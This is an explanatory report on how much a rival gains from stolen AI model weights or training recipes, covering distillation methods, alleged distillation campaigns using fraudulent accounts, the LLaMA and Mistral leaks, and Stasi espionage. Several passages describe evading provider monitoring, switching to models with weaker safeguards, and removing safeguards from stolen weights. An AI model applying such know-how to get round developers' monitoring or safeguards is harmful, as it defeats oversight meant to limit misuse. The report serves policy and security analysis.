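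The stolen model can also grade the new model's answers during reinforcement learning. It scores each answer against a list of criteria, and the training software uses the score as the reward. This is most useful for tasks such as writing a report, where no automatic test can check the result. The thief has to run the stolen model on every answer, and the new model may learn to exploit the grader's errors instead of improving. But a grader doesn't have to be able to produce the answers it judges, so an older model may stay useful as a grader after it has become a poor source of training data.

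The thief can also train on the teacher's full output probabilities. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For the next word in a sentence about a hospital, the teacher might give "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 25% and "surgeon" 10%. A transcript contains only the word the model chose, whereas the full probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as good. The training software adjusts the new model, or student, to minimise

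loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

This is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing the full probabilities for 4 billion tokens of text would take 1.2 petabytes, so a thief would more likely run the two models side by side or save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The thief can also have the student generate its own answers and use the teacher's probabilities at each step to identify where the student went wrong.

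With the weights, a thief can even build the student out of parts of the teacher, which a customer who sees only the teacher's answers can't do. DistilBERT started with every second layer of the model it was distilled from, which probably helps explain why it took so little compute to train.

### How much compute distillation saves

In everyday use, distillation now usually means training a model on a stronger model's written answers, although Epoch AI considers this use of the word inaccurate. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models this way, using answers from R1, its reasoning model. The table shows the scores Epoch AI gives for AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (a larger set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active weights are the weights a model uses for each token.

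| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student did well on MATH, but it solved fewer than a third of the AIME problems. Its 33.8% on GPQA is not far above the 25% that random guessing would give on a four-option test. Alibaba had also pre-trained the students before they learned from the stronger model, so a thief needs a capable model of its own before it can copy a better one's reasoning this way.

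The savings vary as much as the scores. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Other parts of its training may have contributed, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation in that case. OpenAI's mini models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require extensive factual knowledge.

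In April 2026, Epoch AI tentatively guessed that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A threefold saving would raise the hypothetical rival's effective compute from a tenth of the leader's to three tenths, if its methods were otherwise equally good. The estimate is for training on written answers. A thief with the teacher's full probabilities and a copy of its layers might save more, though DistilBERT is weak evidence about frontier models because it is small and old.

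Epoch AI also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. The model has to learn from its own trial and error, which copying a stronger model's answers can't fully replace. A stolen model can help by writing tasks and grading attempts, but the thief still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training.

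### What rivals allegedly get through paid access

Anyone with an account can collect a closed model's answers, so a thief may not need the weights to distil it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers that September.

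| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

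Epoch AI thought MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. Lambert said this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1, and Alibaba's 151 million would total more than a trillion.

The companies allegedly used Claude for more than sample answers. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek had used it to grade answers for reinforcement learning. By September, Anthropic had also alleged that Z.ai used Claude to write practice tasks and filter training data, and that Alibaba used it to develop reinforcement learning environments and research model architecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi allegedly took prompts from their own users' conversations, which would have given them realistic questions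 to train on.

The Alibaba allegation first became public through a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. Anthropic had counted more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. If both of Anthropic's counts were complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, so the campaign grew sharply around the time Anthropic complained about it. Otherwise, the first count missed a large number of exchanges.

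On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of producing the data that DeepSeek allegedly took.

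The advisory states that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They list the American models and skills involved but don't estimate how much distillation improved any Chinese model, so their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work is hard to check.

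China's commerce ministry called US accusations against Chinese AI firms groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique. The foreign ministry dismissed the US advisory on distillation as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

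The commerce ministry had already responded to earlier accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3, in a statement that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The ministry argued that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. It also accused Washington of a double standard, because American companies distil Chinese models.

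One weakness of that comparison is that the Chinese models in question are mostly free to download, while Anthropic forbids the use it complains of. A short delay between releases also does not show that a developer worked independently, since distillation can be quick. The American agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which had been available for only about five weeks when Kimi K3 came out on 16 July.

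Anthropic has published exchange counts and described the campaigns, but outsiders can't check how it traced them to particular companies. It also competes with those companies and supports export controls on chips. Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

### What the weights add

If the allegations are roughly right, a rival can already get more answers than it needs. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. Unlimited answers are therefore probably the least important advantage of stealing weights.

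A thief would also need its own chips to run the model, whereas a customer uses the provider's. Alibaba's alleged campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Handling that many would take about 270 chips if each exchange had 7,700 tokens and each chip could process 1,000 tokens a second. A large developer could spare them, but a small one might prefer to pay for access.

Secrecy is a more valuable benefit of having the weights. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's alleged activity to individual researchers, and it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A provider can learn a good deal about a rival's plans by watching what it asks the model. It can also close the rival's accounts or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training. The developer can't monitor or interfere with a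 thief's use of the model in these ways once the thief has the weights.

The thief would also see the model's full reasoning. Anthropic now shows Claude's customers a summary of its reasoning, partly to make transcripts less useful for distillation, but acknowledges that several companies obtained fuller reasoning anyway. Commercial services also generally don't provide probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which a thief with the weights can calculate for any text.

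The greatest advantage of stealing weights is probably access to models that the public can't use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its restricted models, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Safeguards on public models also seem to matter. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards and turned to models with weaker ones. Stealing the weights of a restricted model would have given Z.ai a better model to distil from, with no monitoring and with safeguards it could remove.

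An important advantage of paid access over stolen weights is that the provider keeps improving the model. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief who had stolen the old model's weights would have had to break in again to get the new one.

### How long a stolen model stays useful for training

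By the earlier estimate, the hypothetical rival has about four months before it can download a free model as good as the one it stole. After that, it can distil the free model instead, with full probabilities and visible reasoning. If a training run takes three months, the rival can finish roughly one new model while the stolen model is still a better teacher than any free one. That new model may be better than anything the rival could have trained with a free teacher, but free teachers will have caught up by the time the rival trains a successor. Distillation therefore probably extends the value of ordinary stolen weights by about one model generation.

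Some uses last longer. Practice tasks written by the stolen model stay useful until new models can solve nearly all of them, and the model may also remain a good grader. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, it reportedly used Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, mainly to grade the answers of another American lab's best model. This is only weak evidence that old graders stay useful, because Anthropic says Z.ai chose Opus 4.6 for its weaker safeguards. A restricted model with unusual abilities could remain a valuable teacher for longer, since other developers may take more than six months to release a free equivalent.

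Continued reinforcement learning could extend the value of stolen weights the most. In Kaplan's comparison, o1 scored much higher than GPT-4o despite having practically the same pre-training loss. Someone who had stolen GPT-4o's weights could therefore have tried to build a model as good as o1 without another large pre-training run, even after GPT-4o had fallen behind. But they would have needed to know how to do the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI was keeping secret.

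## What happened when model weights became public?

There is no public case of a rival exploiting a stolen frontier model. Leaks and open releases are the closest evidence, because they show what people do with weights they did not train. The main difference from theft is that everyone gets the weights at once, so nobody gains an exclusive advantage.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) promised researchers access case by case, under a noncommercial licence. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta filed takedown requests against sites hosting copies, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but the model kept spreading. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company still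 thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

LLaMA was then the most powerful language model that anyone could download, but Google and OpenAI already had better ones, so they had little to gain from its weights. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the largest version scored 63.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while Google's PaLM scored 69.3%. A little fine-tuning raised LLaMA's score to 68.9%, still well below the 77.4% of an existing OpenAI model. OpenAI then released GPT-4 eleven days after the leak.

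The largest LLaMA model took about 21 days to train on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly a million chip-hours. That would have cost between $1.6 million and $4.3 million at the prices implied by two academic teams that fine-tuned LLaMA. But the final training runs of all four models used only about 30% of the electricity that Touvron and colleagues estimated for the whole five-month project. Anyone who downloaded the weights also avoided paying for the rest of the project.

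### Cheap chatbots

The original LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had little training in following instructions. Stanford researchers fixed this within ten days of the leak. They paid less than $500 for an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours for less than $100 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). In blind comparisons judged by the five student authors, the resulting model, Alpaca, won 90 times and the OpenAI model won 89.

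At the end of March, an academic group called LMSYS released Vicuna, a model it made by training the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Training cost around $300. In LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score.

Both results probably overstate the new models' abilities. The Alpaca test used single requests such as writing an email, and the researchers found that Alpaca often got facts wrong. LMSYS called its evaluation "non-scientific" and acknowledged that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics and that GPT-4 was poor at grading them. A few hundred dollars bought a helpful conversational style, while most of the underlying ability came from Meta's training run. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's creators, credited much of its performance to LLaMA. He did not expect the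 work to change competition between companies, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

The table compares the computing used to train these models with the computing used in two of Meta's training runs. It also includes OpenLLaMA, which two researchers trained from scratch using Meta's published recipe. The figures for Vicuna and OpenLLaMA are calculated from the reported training time and speed. The figure for Alpaca excludes the computing OpenAI used to write the examples.

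| Model | Starting point | Chip-hours | Released in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | None | 82,432 (A100) | 24 February |
| Alpaca 7B | LLaMA 7B's weights | 24 (A100) | 13 March |
| LLaMA 13B | None | 135,168 (A100) | 24 February |
| Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B's weights | About 190 (A100) | 30 March |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Meta's published recipe | About 126,000 (Google TPU v4) | 7 June |

The Stanford team may not have needed the leak, because Meta had meant to give access to researchers like them. The leak mattered more to hobbyists. The programmer Simon Willison got the version with 13 billion weights working on a laptop. On 14 March, he noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that LLaMA was already running on an old Pixel 5 phone, at one second per token. A 4chan user turned LLaMA into a chatbot that others prompted to produce hate speech,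 though he said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. In their letter, published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they complained that LLaMA would write a message impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT would refuse to do. They were worried about fraud, malware and harassment. They asked nine questions, none of them about whether a competitor had gained from the leak.

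### Rerunning the recipe

Meta had published most of the training recipe a week before the leak. Touvron and colleagues listed the data sources and their proportions, the number of layers, the learning rates and the batch sizes. They also named three changes to the standard transformer and credited each to earlier work. All the data came from public sources.

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes rebuilding Meta's dataset without knowing which snapshots of the web Meta had used or exactly how it had filtered them. The team chose five snapshots and trained its own filter, adjusting it until about as much text remained as in Meta's version. The company Together AI announced the finished dataset, of about 1.2 trillion tokens, less than eight weeks after Meta announced LLaMA. A week later, Together AI published *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023), so training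 had started quickly too.

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu of Berkeley trained OpenLLaMA on this dataset with Meta's published settings. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* (2023) records that they had to restart in mid-May because they had misconfigured the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, so that it lost line breaks. They still released a finished 7-billion-weight model on 7 June and a 13-billion-weight one on 15 June. The models averaged 0.55 and 0.57 across about 20 measures, the same as Meta's models of those sizes.

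For the two smaller models, having the weights instead of the recipe saved outsiders a little over three months. The advantage was much greater for the largest model, which took Meta more than seven times as many chip-hours to train as the 13-billion-weight one. OpenLLaMA stopped at 13 billion weights, and even that depended on computing from Google and the company Stability AI. Outsiders knew enough to try training a bigger model but didn't have the chips.

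Weber and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-weight model, but it scored 4.1 points below Meta's on a standard set of tests. They blamed gaps in Meta's description of its data and the older chips in the government supercomputer they used, which did not support the number format that modern training recipes rely on. The chips were probably the bigger problem, since OpenLLaMA matched Meta's model using the same rebuilt data.

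Companies could also use OpenLLaMA commercially, while LLaMA's licence allowed only research. Weber and colleagues report that Snowflake, Salesforce and the research institute AI2 used the rebuilt RedPajama data to train later models. None of these was a frontier developer, but they were training new models of their own, whereas Alpaca and Vicuna were fine-tuned versions of LLaMA.

### The Mistral leak

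RAND counted the leak from the French company Mistral as an arguable second case. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the model equalled or beat Mistral's best open-weight model in early tests by users, and that only GPT-4 scored higher on one benchmark.

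Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, he described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so it could start working with a few customers quickly. Mistral had finished that training on the day it released its first open model, four months before the leak. The leaked copy carried a watermark, and it was compressed, which made it easier to run but probably a little worse.

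Mensch didn't seem very worried. He commented on the post that the uploader "might consider attribution", and said the company had made good progress since. A company with better models on the way loses little when an old one leaks. Mistral would have lost more if a competitor had secretly obtained the models it was about to release.

Mistral had built the model from the weights of Meta's Llama 2 and made it much better with further training. This gave the young company something to sell while it developed its own models. It is the clearest of these cases in which weights helped a competing developer. But Mistral also had its own computing cluster and researchers who knew how to improve the model, and it did not keep relying on Llama 2.

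### A military chatbot

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, published a paper about ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work that they had built by fine-tuning a Llama model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) calls the original model Llama 2 13B but gives its release date as February 2023, when the first LLaMA came out. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B. If ChatBIT was built on the first LLaMA, that model was 16 months old when the paper appeared.

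An old model can therefore interest someone who wants a specialised tool, even when it is useless to a company competing at the frontier. It is unclear how good ChatBIT was. Its developers claimed that it beat some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The developers had fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they had achieved much.

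Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce this once the weights were public. Almost any developer whose weights leak will have the same problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one.

### Publishing the method as well

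Meta published both the weights and most of the recipe for LLaMA, but little of the recipe was new. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 is a better test of what a new method adds. DeepSeek published the weights along with a paper explaining how it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason. The paper also described two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or code.

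R1's weights were useful to people who could not have trained such a model. Casper and colleagues note that the weights let outside researchers do safety research on a model close to the frontier. The weights also made it easy to distil R1's reasoning into smaller models, as DeepSeek had done with Alibaba's.

For a competitor that already had a good model of its own, the method was probably worth more than the weights. Mistral is an example. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* that in March 2025 Mensch described a renewed focus on open-source AI to compete with DeepSeek. That June, less than five months after R1's release, Mistral released Magistral, its first reasoning model. According to its paper on Magistral, the company trained it with a modified version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, but started from its own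 models rather than DeepSeek's weights and did not train on reasoning copied from other developers' models.

R1's release only partly explains this. DeepSeek had published the algorithm a year earlier, in a paper on mathematical reasoning, and OpenAI's o1 had already shown that reasoning models worked. Moonshot announced a reasoning model in the same week as R1, too soon to have learned from it. R1 added detailed evidence that a fairly simple form of the method worked in a large model. Mistral might have succeeded without that evidence, but it would probably have had to run more experiments.

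Publishing weights without much of the training method seems to have affected users more than competing developers. The exception is a developer without a strong model of its own, such as Mistral in 2023, which can save a great deal by starting from another developer's weights. By 2025 Mistral had its own models, so it had more use for a training method than for another developer's weights.

### American companies and Chinese models

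Weights now also flow from China to the United States. In April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) quotes their letter to Airbnb, which had said publicly that it preferred Alibaba's Qwen to American alternatives because it was "fast and cheap". The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes a July letter to DoorDash in which the chairs acknowledged that Chinese models could offer competitive capabilities at lower cost and be easier to customise.

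The House Committee on Homeland Security also quotes the chairs' warning that American firms adopting these models are "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". Whatever the security risk, the chairs' examples fit the earlier cases. Airbnb and DoorDash save money by using free weights in their travel and delivery businesses, and neither is trying to build a better model than Alibaba's. Leading American labs are trying to do that, but they already have better models and would learn more from any unpublished methods that let Chinese developers manage with fewer chips.

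### Why a stolen frontier model could be different

No developer in these cases reached the frontier using only someone else's weights. This is weaker evidence against the value of stolen weights than it seems, because none of the weights came from the best model of the time, so copying them could not have been enough to catch up with the leader.

Competitors may also have used public weights without telling anyone. The public learned how Mistral had used Llama 2 only because a customer's employee leaked the resulting model and Mensch explained where it came from. A company that used a leaked model to generate training data or grade answers would have even less reason to mention it, particularly if the licence forbade such use.

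The LLaMA case makes weights look easier to use than they would be today, because a frontier model is far too big to run on a laptop. Fine-tuning greatly improved the cheap chatbots built on LLaMA because LLaMA had received very little post-training. A stolen frontier model would already have been through extensive post-training, so a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning would improve it much less.

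GPT-4 gives a better idea of what a thief could have gained in the same period. At the time of the Mistral leak, more than ten months after GPT-4's release, VentureBeat still described GPT-4 as the best model by most benchmarks. Its main training run had ended seven months before release, so someone who stole it then would have had about 17 months before another company released a better model. By comparison, outsiders matched the two smallest LLaMA models about three months after the leak. But GPT-4's lead was unusually long, and open-weight models are now only a few months behind, so a thief today could not count on anything close to 17 months.

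## Can a rival put stolen knowledge to use?

Mistral could turn DeepSeek's published method into a reasoning model because it already had good models and people who knew how to train them. A company with neither might have been unable to use the same paper. Economists call an organisation's ability to recognise, understand and apply outside knowledge its absorptive capacity.

### Learning from other people's research

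Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that an organisation's ability to use outside knowledge grows largely out of its own research, because people learn new things by connecting them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners.

A company needs more than one well-informed expert to use new knowledge, because the expert's colleagues need enough background to follow the explanation. Hiring is only a partial solution, since newcomers take time to learn the company's equipment and routines. A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field risks what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, in which it no longer recognises which new ideas matter and so sees no reason to invest. Catching up then becomes more expensive every year.

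They had no direct measure of absorptive capacity, so they tested the idea through research budgets. If research helps companies learn from others, companies should do more of it where outside knowledge is useful but hard to apply. They combined data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers in the mid-1970s with a survey of laboratory managers. Research spending rose with the relevance of basic science, which isn't aimed at any particular company's problems, but not with the relevance of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies also tended to spend more on research where more of their competitors' knowledge leaked out, whereas spending should have fallen if leaks only discouraged research.

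This evidence shows what companies spent, but it doesn't show that the bigger spenders learned more. Later work comes closer to showing that. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, in *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, found that research helped industries in twelve rich countries to catch up as well as to innovate. A 2023 review of such studies, *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, likewise identifies education and a country's own research as key.

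A rival that stole a leading developer's laboratory records could run fewer experiments of its own and spend the money on bigger training runs. But its researchers also learn to understand stolen work by running experiments, so the rival would gain less from the next theft.

### East Germany's industrial spies

The closest study of theft itself is about the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, which ran informants in Western companies. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured the effect of their reports on East German industry. According to the working-paper version (Glitz and Meyersson 2017), the Stasi's database listed 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, each with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to industries and so assigned 151,627 of the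 items to 16 sectors.

They checked whether sectors that received more stolen information, relative to their output, narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany over the next three years. Productivity here means the output a sector gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. They allowed for patent applications in both countries, the size of the gap at the start, and anything that stayed the same within a sector over time or affected all sectors in a given year.

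The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson used changes in the flow of information that the Stasi probably hadn't planned. One test used only informants who were already in place in 1970, and another used productive informants who suddenly stopped reporting, many of whom had presumably retired or lost their jobs. Both gave larger effects than the main estimate. They also looked for the same pattern in 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the Stasi's information, and didn't find it.

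According to the published article, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) values the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimate of the effect was only about 6%, so the exact size is uncertain. Either way, the effect was small compared with the productivity gap between the two countries, since West German industry was still nearly three times as productive in 1989.

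About two thirds of the classified items related to computers and electronics, but East Germany still fell further behind West Germany in that sector. West Germany's was 4.8 times as productive as East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

Most of the stolen material was probably useless. Of the items the Stasi's evaluators graded, only 2.8% received the grade "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Items of average grade, about two thirds of the total, had no detectable effect. Items with low grades also seemed to help a little, so the grades were not a perfect guide.

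### Did spying replace research?

East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that espionage displaced some of the country's own research. This displacement was partly intended, and the Stasi claimed to have saved the economy about 75 million marks in research costs. In a news report quoted by OODA Loop, Meyersson says espionage is "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

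The historian Kristie Macrakis makes a similar point in the same report. East German engineers copied IBM's main computer of the 1960s, but spying "hit a wall" when the country tried to make an advanced memory chip, and not for lack of material. The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena ordered documents and samples of a one-megabit chip from the Stasi in November 1986, and informants delivered samples and manufacturing information in 1988.

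The stolen material still seems to have taught East German inventors something, even though their industries patented less. *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) traced more than 25,000 of these inventors after 1990, when most of their employers closed or changed hands. Those in fields where spies had supplied more Western knowledge were more likely to find a new employer and continue inventing.

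### What carries over to AI

Like a Chinese AI developer, East Germany could not buy the best equipment because of a Western embargo. Glitz and Meyersson think that countries with strong central governments, such as China, may still turn stolen information into productivity much as East Germany did.

But East German engineers had few legitimate ways to learn from the West. An AI developer can read papers, download competitors' models and hire their staff, so stolen information adds less to what it already has. The developer also has customers who will leave if its products fall behind, which gives it a stronger reason to keep doing research than a state-owned factory had.

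The study is better evidence about stolen training methods than about stolen weights. The Stasi did steal finished products, but a stolen chip works in only one machine, and East Germany still had to learn how to make more. By contrast, a developer that steals a weights file can copy it onto all its machines.

AI also moves much faster than the industries the Stasi spied on. When evaluators didn't grade an item on arrival, they typically took about four months to grade it. Suppose an AI developer needs that long to work out which stolen claims to trust, its methods are six months behind the leader's, and methods improve sixfold a year. If its own research advances as fast as the leader's, it will have covered four of the six months by then, and the gain from the stolen recipe will have fallen from 2.4-fold to about 1.3-fold.

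### Following a recipe and running a model

To use a whole training recipe, a rival needs engineers who can adapt somebody else's code, a system for collecting and filtering data, and hardware on which the method works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight's value to a thief depends partly on its "transferability", meaning how easily it carries over to other kinds of model and chip. Even skilled people have difficulty following a published recipe, as the OpenLLaMA and RedPajama teams did.

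A thief may have stolen an incomplete recipe, an abandoned version or notes by a researcher who was wrong. It can test each trick in a small training run, but some tricks work only at large scale and others overlap. Testing 20 tricks separately takes 20 runs, and testing them in pairs takes another 190. A rival with experienced researchers can skip most of these runs, because the researchers can guess which tricks matter and which conflict.

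Stolen weights are much easier to use than stolen training methods. The thief needs chips with enough memory, software that splits the model across them, and code that matches the architecture. If the architecture resembles that of a public model, the thief's engineers can adapt free software. If it's unusual and the thief didn't also take the developer's code, the engineers have to write the missing parts. They will usually find out within minutes whether they have succeeded, because a badly assembled model produces nonsense or visibly poor answers, whereas a mistake in a training run may take weeks to show.

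Running the model cheaply for millions of customers is harder and takes specialised engineering. A rival that already sells AI services will have most of the skills this requires, and a thief that wants the model only for its own staff can tolerate some inefficiency.

### Who could absorb a stolen recipe?

Leading Chinese developers clearly could put stolen knowledge to use. Epoch AI gives two of DeepSeek's inventions as examples of great research taste. One, multi-head latent attention, compresses the information a model stores about the text it has already read, so the model needs less memory to run. The other, group relative policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Mistral later adapted. It scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question, which removes the need to train a second model as a judge. Inventing is different from learning from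 others, but Cohen and Levinthal thought the two abilities were very similar. DeepSeek's R1 also achieved strong results with limited compute, which is further evidence of skill.

American labs have more money for staff. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even allowing for lower prices in China, the American labs pay about twice as much. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

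Yet money and talent don't guarantee efficient training. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and guesses that the same is true of Doubao Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Efficiency also varies widely between models from the same developer. A rich company with a large cluster, good engineers and mediocre training methods may be best placed to benefit from stolen ones. In mid-2025 this may have described xAI better than DeepSeek, which had less to learn and fewer chips.

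### Close behind or far behind?

The rivals best able to use a leader's secrets therefore often have the least to learn from them. A company three years behind has much more to learn but may not understand what it has stolen. Economists have treated both a country's distance from the technological frontier and its own knowledge as drivers of catching up since Nelson and Phelps proposed this in 1966 (von Ehrlich, 2013).

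In East Germany, the ability to use stolen information mattered more than how much catching up there was to do. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. A given amount of stolen information, relative to output, narrowed the gap about three times as much in the group with the smallest gap as in the second group, and six times as much as in the third. In the group furthest behind, the effect was smaller still and not statistically significant. They note that Griffith and colleagues found the opposite pattern for ordinary research, with larger returns further from the frontier.

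Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference between the groups. The computer sector was unusually far behind and received an enormous number of reports, many of which must have repeated each other. Most East German sectors were also a long way behind, so these results are weak evidence about a thief who has almost caught up.

A lack of equipment may also limit a rival's use of stolen knowledge. *Knowledge Gaps, Convergence and Growth* (Parello and Venturini, 2025) presents a model in which knowledge from leading economies helps other economies only if they aren't too far behind in capital, meaning machinery and other equipment. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is compute.

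A simple calculation shows how the two forces might combine. As before, methods improve sixfold a year, so a rival *t* years behind gains a factor of 6 to the power *t* if it can use everything it steals. If it can use only a share *s* of the lead, the gain is 6 to the power *s* × *t*. The calculation tries three invented rates, with *s* halving for every additional six months, year or two years of lag.

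| Rival's lag in methods | Gain if it can use everything | Usable share halves every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 year | 6 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | 36 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
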